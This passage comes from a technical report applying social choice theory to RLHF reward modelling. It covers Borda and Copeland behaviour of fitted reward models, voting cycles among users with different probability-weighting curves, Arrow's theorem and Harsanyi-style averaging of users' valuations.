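where both sums now run over the options z other than y. The left side is the average number of Borda points that a voter gives y. Now add 1/2 to both sides, which is σ(0), as if y also faced itself. The right side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the options. This function is the same for every option, and it rises with t. An option therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has more Borda points.

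In the running example, fitting the model to comparisons of whole configurations gives rewards of about 0 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.27 for C. The model predicts that 52% of people prefer B to A, but only 35% do. It gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle and instead matches each option's average success.

This average can favour one option even when a majority prefers another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a system trained on these comparisons would lean towards red, even though three of the five people like blue best.

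The proof also shows that the result depends on how often the developer includes each option in comparisons, because y's Borda score is an average over the options it is compared with. Suppose the developer draws the options for each comparison at random, with A and B equally likely. If C makes up less than 30% of the draws instead of a third, A gets a higher reward than B, even though users' preferences have not changed. The developer may have chosen these proportions only for convenience.

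Noise also affects the result, because P is the share of actual choices, and people do not always choose the option they value more. Suppose each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with differences in value multiplied by 10, as in the earlier example of noisy feedback. Most choices are then close to a coin toss. On average, A wins 50.3% of its comparisons and B wins 50.2%, and the fitted model narrowly puts A first. Users with a larger difference in value between two options choose more consistently, so they have more influence on P than they would have on a count of rankings.

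Real reward models also cannot set each option's reward independently, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Borda result needs unrestricted rewards. It reports that a model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The two answers may differ only slightly in their features, and the fit then gets this comparison wrong to do better on comparisons that affect the total error more. A developer who relies on the Borda count to keep D above A should therefore check that D's fitted reward is higher than A's.

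### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often treat the minority votes as noise. Discarding these votes changes the voting rule, because every P(y, z) is now 1 or 0 and the left side of the equation above counts the majority votes that y wins, which is its Copeland score. The rest of the proof is unchanged, except that the developer needs a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise an option that wins every majority vote would have an infinite reward.

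*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends majority labels for this reason. A reward model trained on them gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the colour example, blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it comes first.

Majority labels do not resolve a cycle. In the running example, each configuration wins one pair and loses one, so the fitted rewards are all equal and training does not favour any of them. The labels also omit how close each vote was, since a 51% majority produces the same label as a 99% majority.

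A developer could also change the formula for the training error, known as the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes one loss to imitate Copeland's rule and another to imitate Kemeny's. It proves that the Copeland loss puts the majority's choice ahead when fitting a single pair. With several pairs, however, the average loss weights each pair by the size of its majority, which Copeland's rule ignores. By this report's own analysis, a very sharp version of the Copeland loss with a negligible penalty has its minimum at Kemeny's ranking, so in the running example it would return A, B, C instead of a three-way tie. The two rules can differ only when the majorities form a cycle, so that is when a developer most needs to know which one the loss follows.

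### When voters can choose lotteries

Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, showed that adding lotteries to the options can create voting cycles even when the options without lotteries have a clear winner. In his example, the 101 Club must choose one form of entertainment for all its members. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. Football and ballet fans both rank the musical second, only slightly above their last choice. The musical beats both football and ballet by 51 votes to 50, so it is the Condorcet winner.

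If the club can also toss a coin between football and ballet, 100 of the 101 members prefer the coin toss to the musical, because an even chance of their favourite is worth more to them than something they barely like. If the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet, the majority preferences form a cycle, because football beats the coin toss by 51 to 50, the musical beats football by 51 to 50, and the coin toss beats the musical.

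Zeckhauser proved that, except in special cases with ties, no lottery can beat every certain option and every other lottery. He assumed expected utility, but the argument also works for rank-dependent users with any increasing w. The following version is original to this report. If a majority prefers X to Y, then moving all of Y's probability to X in any lottery that includes both produces a new lottery that the same majority prefers, by stochastic dominance. Every lottery over several outcomes therefore loses to another lottery or to a certain outcome.

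Only an option with a certain outcome, like the musical, can thus be undefeated. Zeckhauser worked out when this happens with three voters. One voter likes the left option best and the right option least, another has the opposite ranking, and the third prefers the middle option. If the first voter gives the middle option a utility of 0.70, they will accept a lottery between the extremes only if it has at least a 70% chance of the left option. If the second gives the middle option 0.60, they will accept only a lottery with at least a 60% chance of the right option. No lottery can satisfy both, so the middle option is undefeated. If they instead give it 0.40 and 0.20, any lottery between the extremes with a chance of the left option between 40% and 80% beats it.

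Probability weighting can reverse both results. This calculation is also original to the report. A cautious voter with a utility of 0.40 for the middle option needs a chance p with p² above 0.40, or more than 63%. One with a utility of 0.20 needs more than 45%. These chances add up to more than 100%, so the middle option becomes safe. If the voters are hopeful, utilities of 0.70 and 0.60 require chances of only 45% and 37%, so a lottery can now beat the option that was safe under expected utility. Zeckhauser ended his paper by saying that this problem can be avoided when voters are mostly risk averse.

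Unlike the members of the club, users of the assistant agree on which outcomes are better. They would all vote for a configuration that always gave complete answers if the developer could offer one. Their votes cycle over A, B and C because every available configuration is risky.

### When the median user decides

Majority rule works well if the users' rankings are single-crossing. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) defines rankings as single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line so that, for any two options, all the supporters of one are to the left of all the supporters of the other. With an odd number of voters, the majority's ranking is then the same as the median voter's, so it has no cycles. This is because, if the median voter prefers X to Y, everyone who prefers Y is on one side of the median voter. The median voter and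 everyone on the other side prefer X, and together they are a majority.

The three types of user in the running example cannot form such a line, because whichever type is in the middle disagrees with both ends about one pair of options. If cautious users are in the middle, the other two types prefer C to A. If hopeful users are in the middle, the other two prefer A to B, and if inverse-S users are in the middle, the other two prefer B to C.

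A developer who keeps changing the assistant would like a guarantee that covers lotteries nobody has tried yet. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, work out exactly when there is one. They place people in order by a number θ, their type, and consider choices rich enough that the utilities of any two options can be averaged. For any two options and any weights, a third option must exist whose utility to every type is the weighted average of the first two. Their Theorem 2 states that preferences between any two options then cross at most once along the line if and only if the utility of option a to type θ has the form

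u(a, θ) = g₁(a) × f₁(θ) + g₂(a) × f₂(θ) + h(θ).

The functions f₁ and f₂ must each change sign at most once, and the balance between them must shift in only one direction as θ rises. In effect, everyone judges the options by the same two criteria, g₁ and g₂, and differs only in how much weight they give each one. When there is a lowest and a highest type, Kartik and colleagues give an equivalent condition: after a suitable rescaling, each type's utility is a weighted average of the two extreme types' utilities, and the weight on the highest type rises with θ. *Majority Voting Over Lotteries* (Duggan, 2014) also gives sufficient conditions for one voter to decide every vote between lotteries.

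Kartik and colleagues extend their theorem to rank-dependent utility, but they assume that people have the same w and differ in the utilities they assign to outcomes. This report therefore derives the corresponding result for the assistant's users, who share the same utilities but differ in w.

Let w₀ and w₁ be the weighting functions of the two users at the ends of the line. Suppose that every other user's function is

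w(p) = (1 − λ) × w₀(p) + λ × w₁(p),

with λ rising from 0 to 1 along the line. The rank-dependent formula is linear in w, so a user's value for any lottery is the same mixture of the two extreme users' values. For any lotteries X and Y, let d₀ and d₁ be the extreme users' values of X minus their values of Y. The user with weight λ has a difference of (1 − λ) × d₀ + λ × d₁. As λ rises, this follows a straight line, which can change sign only once. The rankings are single-crossing, so the median user decides every vote.

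The condition is also necessary for single crossing if outcomes exist at every level of utility and the developer can offer any lottery over them. Two lotteries can be averaged by halving the height of every step in both staircases, then combining all the steps into one staircase with the most likely steps at the bottom. For every user, whatever their w, the value of the new lottery is the average of the two old values. The same method works for any other weights, so Theorem 2 applies. The rescaling in the condition for extreme types doesn't change the form, because every user gives the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. Each user's w must therefore be a mixture of the two extremes, with a weight that rises along the line.

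The family w(p) = p + θp(1 − p), with θ between −1 and 1, meets the condition. It gives the cautious curve at θ = −1, expected utility at θ = 0 and the hopeful curve at θ = 1. Every curve in between is a mixture of the cautious and hopeful curves, with weight (1 + θ)/2 on the hopeful one. Configuration A has value 0.500 + 0.127θ, B has 0.507 + 0.148θ and C has 0.493 + 0.148θ. All these users prefer B to C. They rank A first if θ is below about −0.32 and last if θ is above about 0.32.

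With one user each at −1, 0 and 1, the rankings are A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A, respectively. B beats A by two votes to one and C by three to none, and A beats C by two to one. The majority ranking is therefore B, A, C, the same as the ranking of the user at 0. The company would also get this majority ranking if its inverse-S users (25%) maximised expected utility instead. B would beat A by 60 to 40, A would beat C by 65 to 35, and the cycle would disappear.

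An outcome without cycles can still be unfair to some people. In this version of the company, the 25% in the middle get exactly the ranking they prefer. The cautious 40% lose to them whenever the two groups disagree, no matter how strongly the cautious group feels.

### How three weighting curves create a cycle

Majority rule can produce cycles even when one number describes each user's attitude to risk. In Prelec's one-parameter curve, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), the exponent α orders users from those who distort probabilities most to those who maximise expected utility at α = 1, but any three different exponents allow a majority cycle. The proof below, which is original to this report, covers any three smooth weighting functions that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the other two.

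The slopes of three such functions are also linearly independent. If some weighted sum of the slopes were zero everywhere, the same weighted sum of the functions would be constant. That constant would be zero because every w(0) is 0, contradicting the functions' independence. So there are three chances q₁ > q₂ > q₃ at which the slopes of the three functions form an invertible 3 × 3 matrix.

Take a configuration of the assistant whose chances of reaching the three steps are q₁, q₂ and q₃, and change these chances by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. The value to user i changes by approximately

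1/3 × [wᵢ′(q₁) × δ₁ + wᵢ′(q₂) × δ₂ + wᵢ′(q₃) × δ₃].

Because the matrix is invertible, the developer can produce any pattern of small changes in the three users' values by making small changes to the chances. For a small positive number ε, the developer creates three configurations. The first changes the values to users 1, 2 and 3 by about 2ε, 0 and ε. The second changes them by about ε, 2ε and 0, and the third by about 0, ε and 2ε. User 1 ranks the configurations first, second, third. User 2 ranks them second, third, first, and user 3 ranks them third, first, second. The approximation error shrinks faster than ε, so these rankings are correct when ε is small enough. If each user stands for a group with less than half of the votes, the majority preferences form a cycle.

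Prelec's curves with three different exponents are linearly independent. Suppose a weighted sum of the three is zero everywhere. As p approaches 0, the ratio of the curve with the smallest exponent to each of the others grows without bound, so its coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument with the remaining two curves shows that their coefficients are also zero.

The cycle can arise with ordinary configurations. In an example constructed for this report, E gives a misleading answer 10% of the time, no answer 40%, a partly useful answer 49% and a complete answer 1%. F gives a misleading answer 2% of the time, no answer 56% and a partly useful answer 42%. G gives a misleading answer 5% of the time, no answer 47% and a partly useful answer 48%.

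| Prelec's α | E | F | G | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.421 | 0.407 | E, F, G |
| 0.75 | 0.447 | 0.452 | 0.450 | F, G, E |
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.467 | 0.477 | G, E, F |

The users at both ends prefer E to F. The expected-utility maximiser prefers E because it gives more useful answers overall, while the user with α = 0.5 prefers it because they give its 1% chance of a complete answer a weight of 12%. The user in the middle prefers F because they give that chance a weight of only 4%, too little to make up for E's extra misleading answers.

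Kartik and colleagues found the same problem with patience. A person's discount factor measures how much they value later benefits compared with earlier ones. For any three people with different discount factors, there are two streams of payments such that the most and least patient prefer one and the person in between prefers the other. Ordering people by discount factor therefore does not guarantee that their preference between two options switches at most once along that order.

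The proof guarantees a cycle over some three configurations, but these may not be the three that a developer wants to compare. The differences in the table are also small. The user with α = 0.75 values F only 0.0015 more than G, so noisy votes might not reveal the cycle. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that suggest cycles are rare in real elections, but elections between candidates are a limited guide to votes on risky AI configurations.

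Developers can use a fast algorithm from Elkind and colleagues to test whether their users' rankings are single-crossing. Elkind and colleagues also prove that a single-crossing set of rankings of m options contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. With three configurations the limit is four of the six possible rankings, so if users submit five or six different rankings, no ordering of the users will make the set single-crossing. The test covers only the configurations that users have ranked, so even if the rankings pass, the next update may still start a cycle.

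## What no ranking-based rule can achieve

Each rule in the previous section has a defect. The Borda count can reverse its ranking of A and B when C is removed, and majority votes can form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every ranking-based rule has some defect of this kind unless it lets one user decide the outcome.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose that there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two users. A rule takes the users' rankings and returns a collective ranking. According to Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all of these conditions:

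- The rule works for every combination of rankings that the users could submit.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive. It compares every pair of options, possibly as a tie, and if X is at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
- If every user prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y (unanimity).
- The collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how users rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
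- There is no dictator, meaning a user whose preference between any two options always prevails, whatever the others want.

The usual proof shows that a rule with the first four properties must have a dictator. A group of users is decisive for X over Y if the rule ranks X above Y whenever everyone in the group prefers X to Y, whatever the other users think.

The first step is to show that a group that can decide one pair against everyone else's opposition can decide every pair. Suppose the rule ranks configuration A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A and everyone else prefers B. Now suppose the group ranks A first, B second and C third, while everyone else ranks B first, with A and C in either order. The rule ranks A above B by assumption and B above C by unanimity, so it ranks A above C by transitivity. This holds however the others rank A against C, and by independence the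 position of B cannot affect the result, so the group is decisive for A over C. Repeating the argument with the configurations in different roles covers every other pair.

The second step shows that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the configurations A, B, C, like cautious users, the second ranks them B, C, A, like hopeful users, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B, like inverse-S users. The whole group prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. If the rule also ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part against everyone else, so by the first step the first part is decisive for every pair. If it does not rank A above C, it must rank B above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part is decisive.

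Unanimity makes the group of all users decisive. Repeatedly splitting this group eventually leaves a single decisive user, the dictator.

### Six rankings from the same utilities

The first condition is reasonable for the assistant, even though its users agree on the utility of every outcome. Differences in w alone can produce all six strict rankings of A, B and C, a result derived for this report. If the users' agreement ruled out enough rankings, Arrow's theorem would not apply.

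Four of the six rankings come from the cautious, hopeful, inverse-S and expected-utility users. The fifth, A, C, B, arises when w rises mostly between 0.85 and 0.93. Such a user cares about little except the chance of avoiding a misleading answer, which is 93% for A, 92% for C and 85% for B. The sixth, C, B, A, arises when w rises mostly between 0.07 and 0.15. The ranking then depends mainly on the chance of a complete answer, which is 15% for C, 8% for B and 7% for A.

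The curves don't have to be so extreme. Cubing the probabilities instead of squaring them is enough.

| Users | w(p) | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | p² | 0.373 | 0.359 | 0.346 | A, B, C |
| Very cautious | p³ | 0.310 | 0.273 | 0.284 | A, C, B |
| Expected utility | p | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.493 | B, A, C |
| Hopeful | 2p − p² | 0.627 | 0.654 | 0.641 | B, C, A |
| Inverse-S | 2p − 3p² + 2p³ | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.517 | C, A, B |
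| Very hopeful | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 0.690 | 0.716 | 0.727 | C, B, A |

Suppose a developer wants a rule that can handle any combination of these six types. Even if the rule uses each user's exact w, independence requires the collective ranking of each pair to depend only on how users rank that pair. The proof above used only strict rankings of three options and let every user have any of the six, so it applies here. A transitive rule that satisfies unanimity and independence therefore has a dictator over A, B and C.

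Adding configuration D does not remove the dictator. All six rankings of B, C and D are also possible, although expected utility ties B with D and ranking B first, D second and C last requires a slightly hopeful curve. These three configurations must therefore also have a dictator. It is the same person, because two different dictators could disagree about B and C.

### Asking for rankings of lotteries

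A ranking of three configurations does not show how strongly a user prefers one to another. The developer could also ask users to rank random assignments, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If a user who maximises expected utility finds this as good as B for certain, B is 70% of the way from C to A on that user's utility scale. The developer might hope that this extra information would avoid Arrow's result.

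Measuring users' utilities on a scale doesn't help as long as independence applies to pairs. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the developer can always set the worse of two options to 0 and the better to 1, which leaves only the information about which one the user prefers. Brandl and Brandt (2017) show in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* how a rule that uses more than these pairwise preferences violates independence. Suppose that one user gives options X, Y and Z utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. Adding the utilities puts X ahead of Y by 1.33 to 1. If the first user's utility for Y rises to 0.5, Y leads by 1.5 to 1.33, although both users still rank X and Y as they did before.

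A weaker form of independence, which might seem fairer, lets the collective ranking of lotteries over any set of options depend on everything the users say about lotteries over that set. When comparing lotteries over A, B and C, the developer could then consider that a user places B 70% of the way from C to A. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's impossibility would still hold. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) proved this for expected-utility preferences in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, assuming also that the collective preferences change continuously with the users'. The proof needs at least four options. With only three, Arrow's theorem gives one user control over the ranking of the options themselves, but not necessarily over the ranking of lotteries.

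Schmeidler and Kalai considered the continuity assumption essential. According to Brandl and Brandt, Hylland (1980) later pointed out that it is not required, in a comment also titled *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when users report numerical utilities, provided that the result does not change when a user rescales their own utilities. Sen's proof allowed users to have any utilities, but the utilities of lotteries must follow the expected-utility formula. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) proves that the theorem still holds under this restriction.

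### Allowing collective cycles

Transitivity is the condition that many theorists have been most willing to give up. Its main practical purpose is to guarantee that some option is best, but when lotteries are available, other conditions can guarantee this. Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that if preferences are continuous and convex, every closed set of lotteries that contains all mixtures of its members has a lottery to which nothing in the set is preferred. Continuous means that a very small change in a lottery doesn't reverse a strict preference. Convex means that mixing preserves preferences, so if two lotteries are each better than a third, any random mixture of the two is also better than the third.

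Brandl and Brandt therefore ask which rules satisfy unanimity and independence if users' preferences and collective preferences only have to be continuous, convex and, in a technical sense, symmetric. They also require anonymity, meaning that swapping two users' preferences does not change the result. They use the weaker independence condition, which concerns lotteries over a set of options. They assume a wide variety of users, including some who are indifferent between all options and, for every possible user, another with exactly opposite preferences.

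They prove in Theorem 1 that, with at least four options, such a rule exists only if every user compares two lotteries by imagining an independent draw from each and preferring the lottery more likely to produce the better option. A user's ranking of the sure options then determines their preference between any two lotteries, so users who rank the options the same way cannot differ in their attitudes to risk.

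The reason is that the two main conditions conflict. Unanimity applies to lotteries as well as sure options, so the collective preferences have to depend on how strongly users feel. Under independence, the collective preference between two options can depend only on how users rank those two, which doesn't show how strongly they feel. The conditions are compatible if every strict preference between two sure options counts as equally strong.

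Users who chose configurations in this way would judge them by the same win rates as the comparisons of finished answers, so all those who agree on the order of the four outcomes would rank the configurations B, A, C. They would also prefer a configuration with a 51% chance of a complete answer and a 49% chance of a misleading one to a guaranteed partly useful answer, because the risky configuration would turn out better slightly more often.

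A single user can have cyclic preferences under this method, as an example from Brandl and Brandt shows when applied to the assistant's four outcomes. Configuration X never answers. Y gives a complete answer 40% of the time and a misleading one 60% of the time. Z gives a partly useful answer 60% of the time and a misleading one 40% of the time. X beats Y in 60% of cases. Y beats Z in 40% of cases, loses in 36% and ties in the rest. Z beats X in 60% of cases. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna in which people did choose in such cycles, so the method could plausibly describe some choices. But it excludes everyone who maximises expected utility over more than two levels of outcome.

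When all users do compare lotteries in this way, and there are at least five options, exactly one anonymous rule satisfies the conditions. Suppose we draw one option from each of two lotteries and pick a user at random. The rule ranks higher the lottery whose option the user is more likely to prefer. The lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

### Why the theorem applies to curved weighting only by analogy

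Brandl and Brandt's theorem does not cover the assistant's users, because curved rank-dependent preferences violate convexity. Convexity requires that if a user finds two lotteries equally good, a coin toss between them is just as good. A cautious user assigns a value of about 0.33 both to getting no answer for certain and to a 58% chance of a complete answer with a 42% chance of a misleading one. A coin toss between these has a 79% chance of avoiding a misleading answer and a 29% chance of giving a complete one, so its value is 1/3 × 0.79² + 2/3 × 0.29² = 0.26, which is below the value of either lottery.

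The same calculation gives 0.39 for a hopeful user, who needs only an 18% chance of a complete answer to match the sure outcome, and 0.32 for an inverse-S user, who needs 24%. The cautious and inverse-S users dislike the coin toss, and the hopeful user prefers it to both lotteries it combines.

The theorem's richness assumption also fails if the sure options are the assistant's four outcomes, because it would require users who prefer misleading answers to complete ones. A developer can therefore treat the theorem as a warning that independence and attitudes to risk are hard to combine, but not as a proof about these users. The proof from the six rankings does apply to them. It doesn't need convexity, but it assumes that the collective ranking is transitive.

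### When expected utility leads to approval voting

Brandl and Brandt also show that when users and the collective must all maximise expected utility, an anonymous rule that satisfies unanimity and independence exists only if every user sorts the sure options into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each class. With at least four options and enough variety among the users, the only such rule is approval voting, which ranks options by how many users find them acceptable and lotteries by the expected number of approvals.

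The core of the proof that users can have only two classes also applies to two users of the assistant. Suppose a cautious user and an inverse-S user disagree about how to rank A and C, and also about how to rank B and C. Earlier steps in the proof show that the rule treats all pairs of options alike, so with anonymity both disagreements must produce ties. By transitivity, A and B are then tied. But both users prefer A to B, so unanimity requires A to rank above B.

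The only part of expected utility this argument uses is that the collective ranking is transitive. If a developer requires every one-against-one disagreement to end in a tie, no transitive rule can satisfy both unanimity and independence, even for this team of two.

Approval voting would avoid the contradiction only by losing information. The assistant's users distinguish three levels of value among A, B and C, but an approval ballot records only two, so each user would have to decide how many configurations to approve. If all the staff of the company from the previous section approve their top two, B wins with 75% approval, ahead of A with 65% and C with 60%. If they approve only their favourite, A wins with 40%.

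### What each escape costs

A developer who gives up independence can use the Borda count or Kemeny's rule, but has to accept that other options affect the choice between two. Brandl and Brandt recall Sen's distinction between two versions of the Borda count. The broad version scores every option that might ever be available and keeps those scores. If the company withdraws C, B still beats A, although most of the staff prefer A. The narrow version recounts with only the available options. It ignores opinions about C, but the winner changes from B to A when C is withdrawn, so the company's choices don't fit any single ranking.

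Some economists think independence was never worth keeping. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls it "an unfortunate idea" and blames it on logical positivism's influence on welfare economics. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, repeat Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first plan, and we might choose it if these rankings were all we knew. We can see that the fifth child has much more at stake only by comparing these plans with other possibilities, such as plans under which one of the other children would die.

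The example is persuasive about the toys, but the developer still has to decide which other options count. Peitler and Schlag propose that the rule may ignore an unavailable option only if each user finds it exactly as good as some mixture of the remaining ones. Together with their other conditions, this leads to a rule that rescales each user's utilities so that their worst possible option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them up. The result depends on the list of possible options, since adding a terrible one changes the scale for everyone who finds it worse than all the others.

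Dropping independence does not remove every impossibility. Chichilnisky proved in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* that, with a finite number of options, no rule for combining expected-utility preferences can be continuous, be anonymous and respect unanimity. The assistant's users avoid this problem because they agree about the outcomes. The average of their weighting functions is also a weighting function. It changes smoothly with each user's w and equals the common w if they all share one.

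Giving up transitivity creates different problems. Majority voting satisfies unanimity, independence and anonymity, but it can leave the company without a best configuration. Sen studied a milder change, in which strict collective preferences must be transitive but ties need not be. A developer could then rank one configuration above another when at least one user prefers it and no user prefers the other, and treat every other pair as tied. This rule never produces a cycle, but it gives every user a veto. In the company, A, B and C would all tie, and the only strict ranking involving A would place D above it. Sen concluded in 1995 that the "arbitrariness of power" behind Arrow's dictator persists in some form as long as collective preferences must avoid cycles.

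Restricting the kinds of users can remove the impossibility. Majority rule is transitive if the median user decides every vote. Much weaker restrictions also work, as an example constructed for this report shows. Suppose the number of users is odd and none of them is very hopeful, so nobody ranks the configurations in the order C, B, A. The developer decides between A and B, and between B and C, by majority vote, but places A above C unless every user prefers C to A.

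The resulting ranking is always transitive. If somebody prefers A to C, a cycle would require one majority for C over B and another for B over A. Two majorities always share at least one member, who would have to rank the configurations C, B, A, and nobody does. If everyone prefers C to A, the only possible rankings are B, C, A and C, A, B. A cycle would then require majorities for A over B and for B over C, but no user could belong to both. The rule also satisfies unanimity and independence, and has no dictator when there are at least three users.

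So the theorem needs all six rankings, and removing just one of them makes a rule possible. But that rule distributes power very unevenly. In a company with 10,001 employees, one cautious person could keep A above C against everyone else's wishes. The rule's guarantee also fails if very hopeful users join. When they are a majority and one cautious user is present, the rule places A above C, C above B and B above A. A developer cannot choose new users' attitudes to risk, and refusing to count one of the six rankings would mean ignoring the people who hold it.

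The remaining way to avoid this impossibility is to use strength of preference and compare it between people, which means dropping Sen's condition that rescaling one person's utilities must not matter. Independence then becomes much easier to satisfy, because the collective ranking of two lotteries may depend on the actual utilities users assign to them. Mongin proved that a weighted sum of utilities satisfies this version of independence when users maximise expected utility. It is the only rule allowed if the collective must also maximise expected utility and be indifferent whenever every user is.

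To make such comparisons, the developer would have to treat a hopeful user's gain from replacing A with B as about twice as large as a cautious user's loss. This holds even though the assistant's users seem well suited to comparison, since they all value a misleading answer at 0 and a complete answer at 1.

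## Combining users' valuations instead of their rankings

A developer who accepts such comparisons between people can add up the users' valuations of each configuration and choose the one with the highest total. A ranking by totals can't form a cycle, and withdrawing C doesn't change the totals for A and B. The main argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that under certain conditions a group must add its members' valuations.

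### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that every member of the group maximises expected utility, and that the collective ranking does so too, with utilities of its own. He also used a stronger form of the unanimity condition. If every user is indifferent between two lotteries, they must tie in the collective ranking. If at least one user prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first must rank higher. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the conclusion as a formula for the collective value of any lottery p:

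W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Here Uᵢ(p) is user i's expected utility, the weights aᵢ are positive, and b is a constant.

The proof starts from the requirement that two lotteries must tie if they give every user the same expected utility, so the collective value can depend only on the users' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each user's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the collective value is the average of the two collective values. The same holds for uneven mixtures, with weighted averages. The collective value must therefore be a weighted sum of the users' expected utilities plus a constant, because only functions of this form preserve the averages for every mixture.

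The proof assumes that both the users and the group follow expected utility, but cautious users don't. In the previous section, a cautious user valued two lotteries at 0.33 each but a coin toss between them at only 0.26.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that the weights are unique if, for each user, there are two lotteries between which only that user has a preference. Equal weights also require that swapping the users' utilities doesn't change the collective ranking. They also prove that, once the collective ranking depends only on utilities, the independence axiom of expected utility is equivalent to a rule that lets the ranking use the size of one user's gain relative to another's loss, but not which of them is better off overall.

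Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure how well off anybody is. If positive utilities represent someone's ranking of lotteries, so do their cubes, but adding the cubes can lead to a different collective choice. Mongin and Pivato consider this unresolved, since further assumptions might justify one scale over the others. The running example avoids the problem by defining utilities as measures of how good each outcome is.

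### Averaging the weighting functions

A version of the theorem still holds for the assistant's users because they share the same utilities, even though they don't maximise expected utility. Suppose the developer writes B's results on 100 cards and lays them in a row from best to worst: 8 complete answers, 51 partly useful ones, 26 with no answer and 15 misleading ones. A user will receive one card. Someone who maximises expected utility treats every position as equally likely.

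A user with a curved w values B as if some positions in the row were likelier than others, with a chance w(p) of landing in the first share p. Cautious users give extra weight to the unlucky end of the row, hopeful users to the lucky end, and inverse-S users to both ends. Mathematically, w has the form of a probability distribution over how lucky the draw is, whether or not the user believes in it. Under this distribution, the chance of landing on a card that reaches step k is w(Gₖ), which is the step's weight in the rank-dependent formula.

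Now give user i a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and let w̄ be the weighted average of the users' functions. Since each valuation is linear in w, the average valuation of a configuration is

1/3 × [w̄(G₂) + w̄(G₃) + w̄(G₄)].

The average w̄ is itself a weighting function, so the group values lotteries as a rank-dependent user would and therefore satisfies dominance. If every user prefers one configuration to another, the preferred configuration has the higher average valuation, so unanimity also holds.

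For the company with 40% cautious, 35% hopeful and 25% inverse-S staff, w̄(p) = 1.2p − 0.7p² + 0.5p³. The table compares this company with one that has equal numbers of each type.

| Staff | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% cautious, 35% hopeful, 25% inverse-S | 0.4937 | 0.4934 | 0.4919 | A, B, C |
| One third of each | 0.5000 | 0.4988 | 0.5012 | C, A, B |

A more general form of Harsanyi's theorem shows that averaging is the only method of its kind. Harsanyi used coin tosses to average everyone's valuations at once. Here the developer can instead halve the steps of two staircases and combine them, as in the earlier proof about the median user. As long as outcomes exist at every level of utility, each user values the combined staircase at the average of their values for the original two.

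The combinations of valuations that the users and the group can have then form a convex set, meaning that any combination between two possible ones is also possible. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* that, in this case, the stronger unanimity condition holds if and only if the collective valuation is a sum of the users' valuations with positive weights. They credit De Meyer and Mongin with the result for finite groups and ordinary numerical values.

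This report derives what the theorem implies for w. Suppose the group also uses rank-dependent utility, with the shared utilities and some function w₀. A lottery that gives a complete answer with probability p, and a misleading answer otherwise, is worth wᵢ(p) to user i and w₀(p) to the group, so w₀ must be a weighted average of the users' functions. McCarthy and colleagues use the same theorem to show when a group's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities. That method is called linear opinion pooling, and the result for w₀ applies the same averaging to weighting functions.

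### How much the averages can decide

A beats B by only 0.0003 in the first company. If slightly more than 0.7% of the staff changed from cautious to hopeful, B would beat A. B would tie with A if about one more request in 1,200 produced a complete answer instead of a partly useful one. Replacing the inverse-S curve with Prelec's (α = 0.65) also puts B ahead, by 0.490 to 0.489. No developer could estimate users' attitudes precisely enough to rely on a lead this small.

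Users may care about the choice between A and B even when the averages are nearly tied. Replacing B with A lowers each hopeful user's valuation by 0.028, over ninety times the group's average gain. The losses and gains nearly cancel only because the developer counts them on the same scale.

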